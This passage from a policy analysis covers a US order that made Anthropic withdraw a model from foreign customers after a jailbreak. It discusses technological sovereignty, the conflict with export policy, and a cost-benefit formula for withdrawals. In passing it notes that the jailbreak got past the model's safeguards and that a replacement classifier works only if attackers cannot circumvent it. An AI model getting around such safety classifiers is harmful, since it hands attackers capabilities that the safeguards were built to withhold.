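Customers outside the United States learned on 12 June that the US government could cut off an American model overnight. The European Commission said that the episode underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty, according to the Los Angeles Times. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, called it "a massive wake-up call". Neither man exaggerated what had happened, though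 both had reasons to sound alarmed, since Retailleau was campaigning and Gomez sells an alternative to American models.

The US government has the same fear about its own suppliers. In a memorandum of 5 June, according to Just Security, the president told national security agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that US forces depend on. A week later the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off allied governments, some of which were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

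The order also conflicted with the administration's trade policy. Since July 2025 the administration has run a programme to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software. Ball told Axios that removing the best models from all foreign use so abruptly showed that the programme's strategy was "no longer relevant" to decision makers. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Hoefer expects companies to plan for suddenly losing part of their technology, but thinks the order could be a one-off. The White House said it was balancing innovation against national security.

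It is unclear how many customers have left. The five senators note that the share price of one Chinese laboratory under US trade restrictions roughly doubled after the order. Investors evidently expected some customers to switch, though share prices in this industry move for many reasons. Fable 5 also came back after 18 days, and a customer who needs the best available model may accept the risk. Steptoe advises law firms not to let anything critical depend on a single model, advice a firm can follow without giving up American models.

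Hedging also creates a problem that the senators mention only briefly. The safest protection against a foreign shutdown is to run an open-weight model on one's own servers, and many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Once customers switch to one, later withdrawal orders can't affect them, even when the orders are justified. Using the power to order withdrawals often or carelessly would therefore make it less effective. This is a reason to reserve it for serious dangers, and perhaps to exempt trusted allies, which Lutnick's order did not do.

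### When a withdrawal is worth its cost

Much of the disagreement over Fable 5 is about how much harm the flawed model adds. As a rough rule, withdrawing a model pays if

**daily probability of an attack × share of the harm due to the model × harm from the attack > daily cost of withdrawal**

The harm due to the model is the harm that would not occur if attackers had only their other tools. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance each day of an attack that does $1 billion of harm, and that withdrawing the model costs its users and developer $5 million a day. The expected harm from all such attacks, including those made without the model, is then $10 million a day.

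If other tools are nearly as good, the model's share of the expected harm might be 2%. It would then add $0.2 million a day, far below the cost of withdrawal, and should stay available. If attackers could do little without it, its share might be 90%, or $9 million a day, and it should be withdrawn. The break-even share is 50%.

The probability, the harm and the cost are the same in both cases, so the answer depends only on how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models mattered so much for this reason. The company was in effect arguing that the jailbreak added almost nothing, while officials who feared the capabilities behind the safeguards assumed it added much more.

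Officials usually have to act before they know the share. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that the share is 90% and a 70% chance that it is 2%. The expected harm is 0.3 × $9 million + 0.7 × $0.2 million, or $2.84 million a day, so they should leave the model up for the moment. They would need to be about 55% sure that the share is 90% to justify an immediate withdrawal.

They should also find out quickly. Over 18 days, leaving the model up without a test would cost $51 million on average, and withdrawing it without a test would cost $90 million. Testing it for two days while it stays up, then acting on the result, would cost about $32 million. This optimistically assumes that the test is cheap and accurate, but a good test is much better here than a quick guess in either direction.

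A patch also changes the calculation. If a new classifier removed 99% of what the model adds for attackers, the high figure would fall from $9 million to $90,000 a day, and the model should return. This holds only if attackers can't get around the classifier.

The formula treats a small chance of a disaster as no worse than a certain loss of the same average size, though a government may reasonably accept a higher cost to avoid irreversible harm. It adds up dollars regardless of who loses them, so a dollar of a developer's lost sales counts the same as a dollar of damage to a stranger's hospital records. It treats the probability of an attack as fixed, although removing a tool that defenders rely on could raise it. The $5 million also excludes slower effects, such as foreign customers leaving for good or critics keeping quiet because they have seen what happened to Anthropic. Finally, the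 formula assumes that a withdrawal stops attackers from using the model. If people have already downloaded an open-weight model, the government could incur most of the cost while preventing almost none of the harm.
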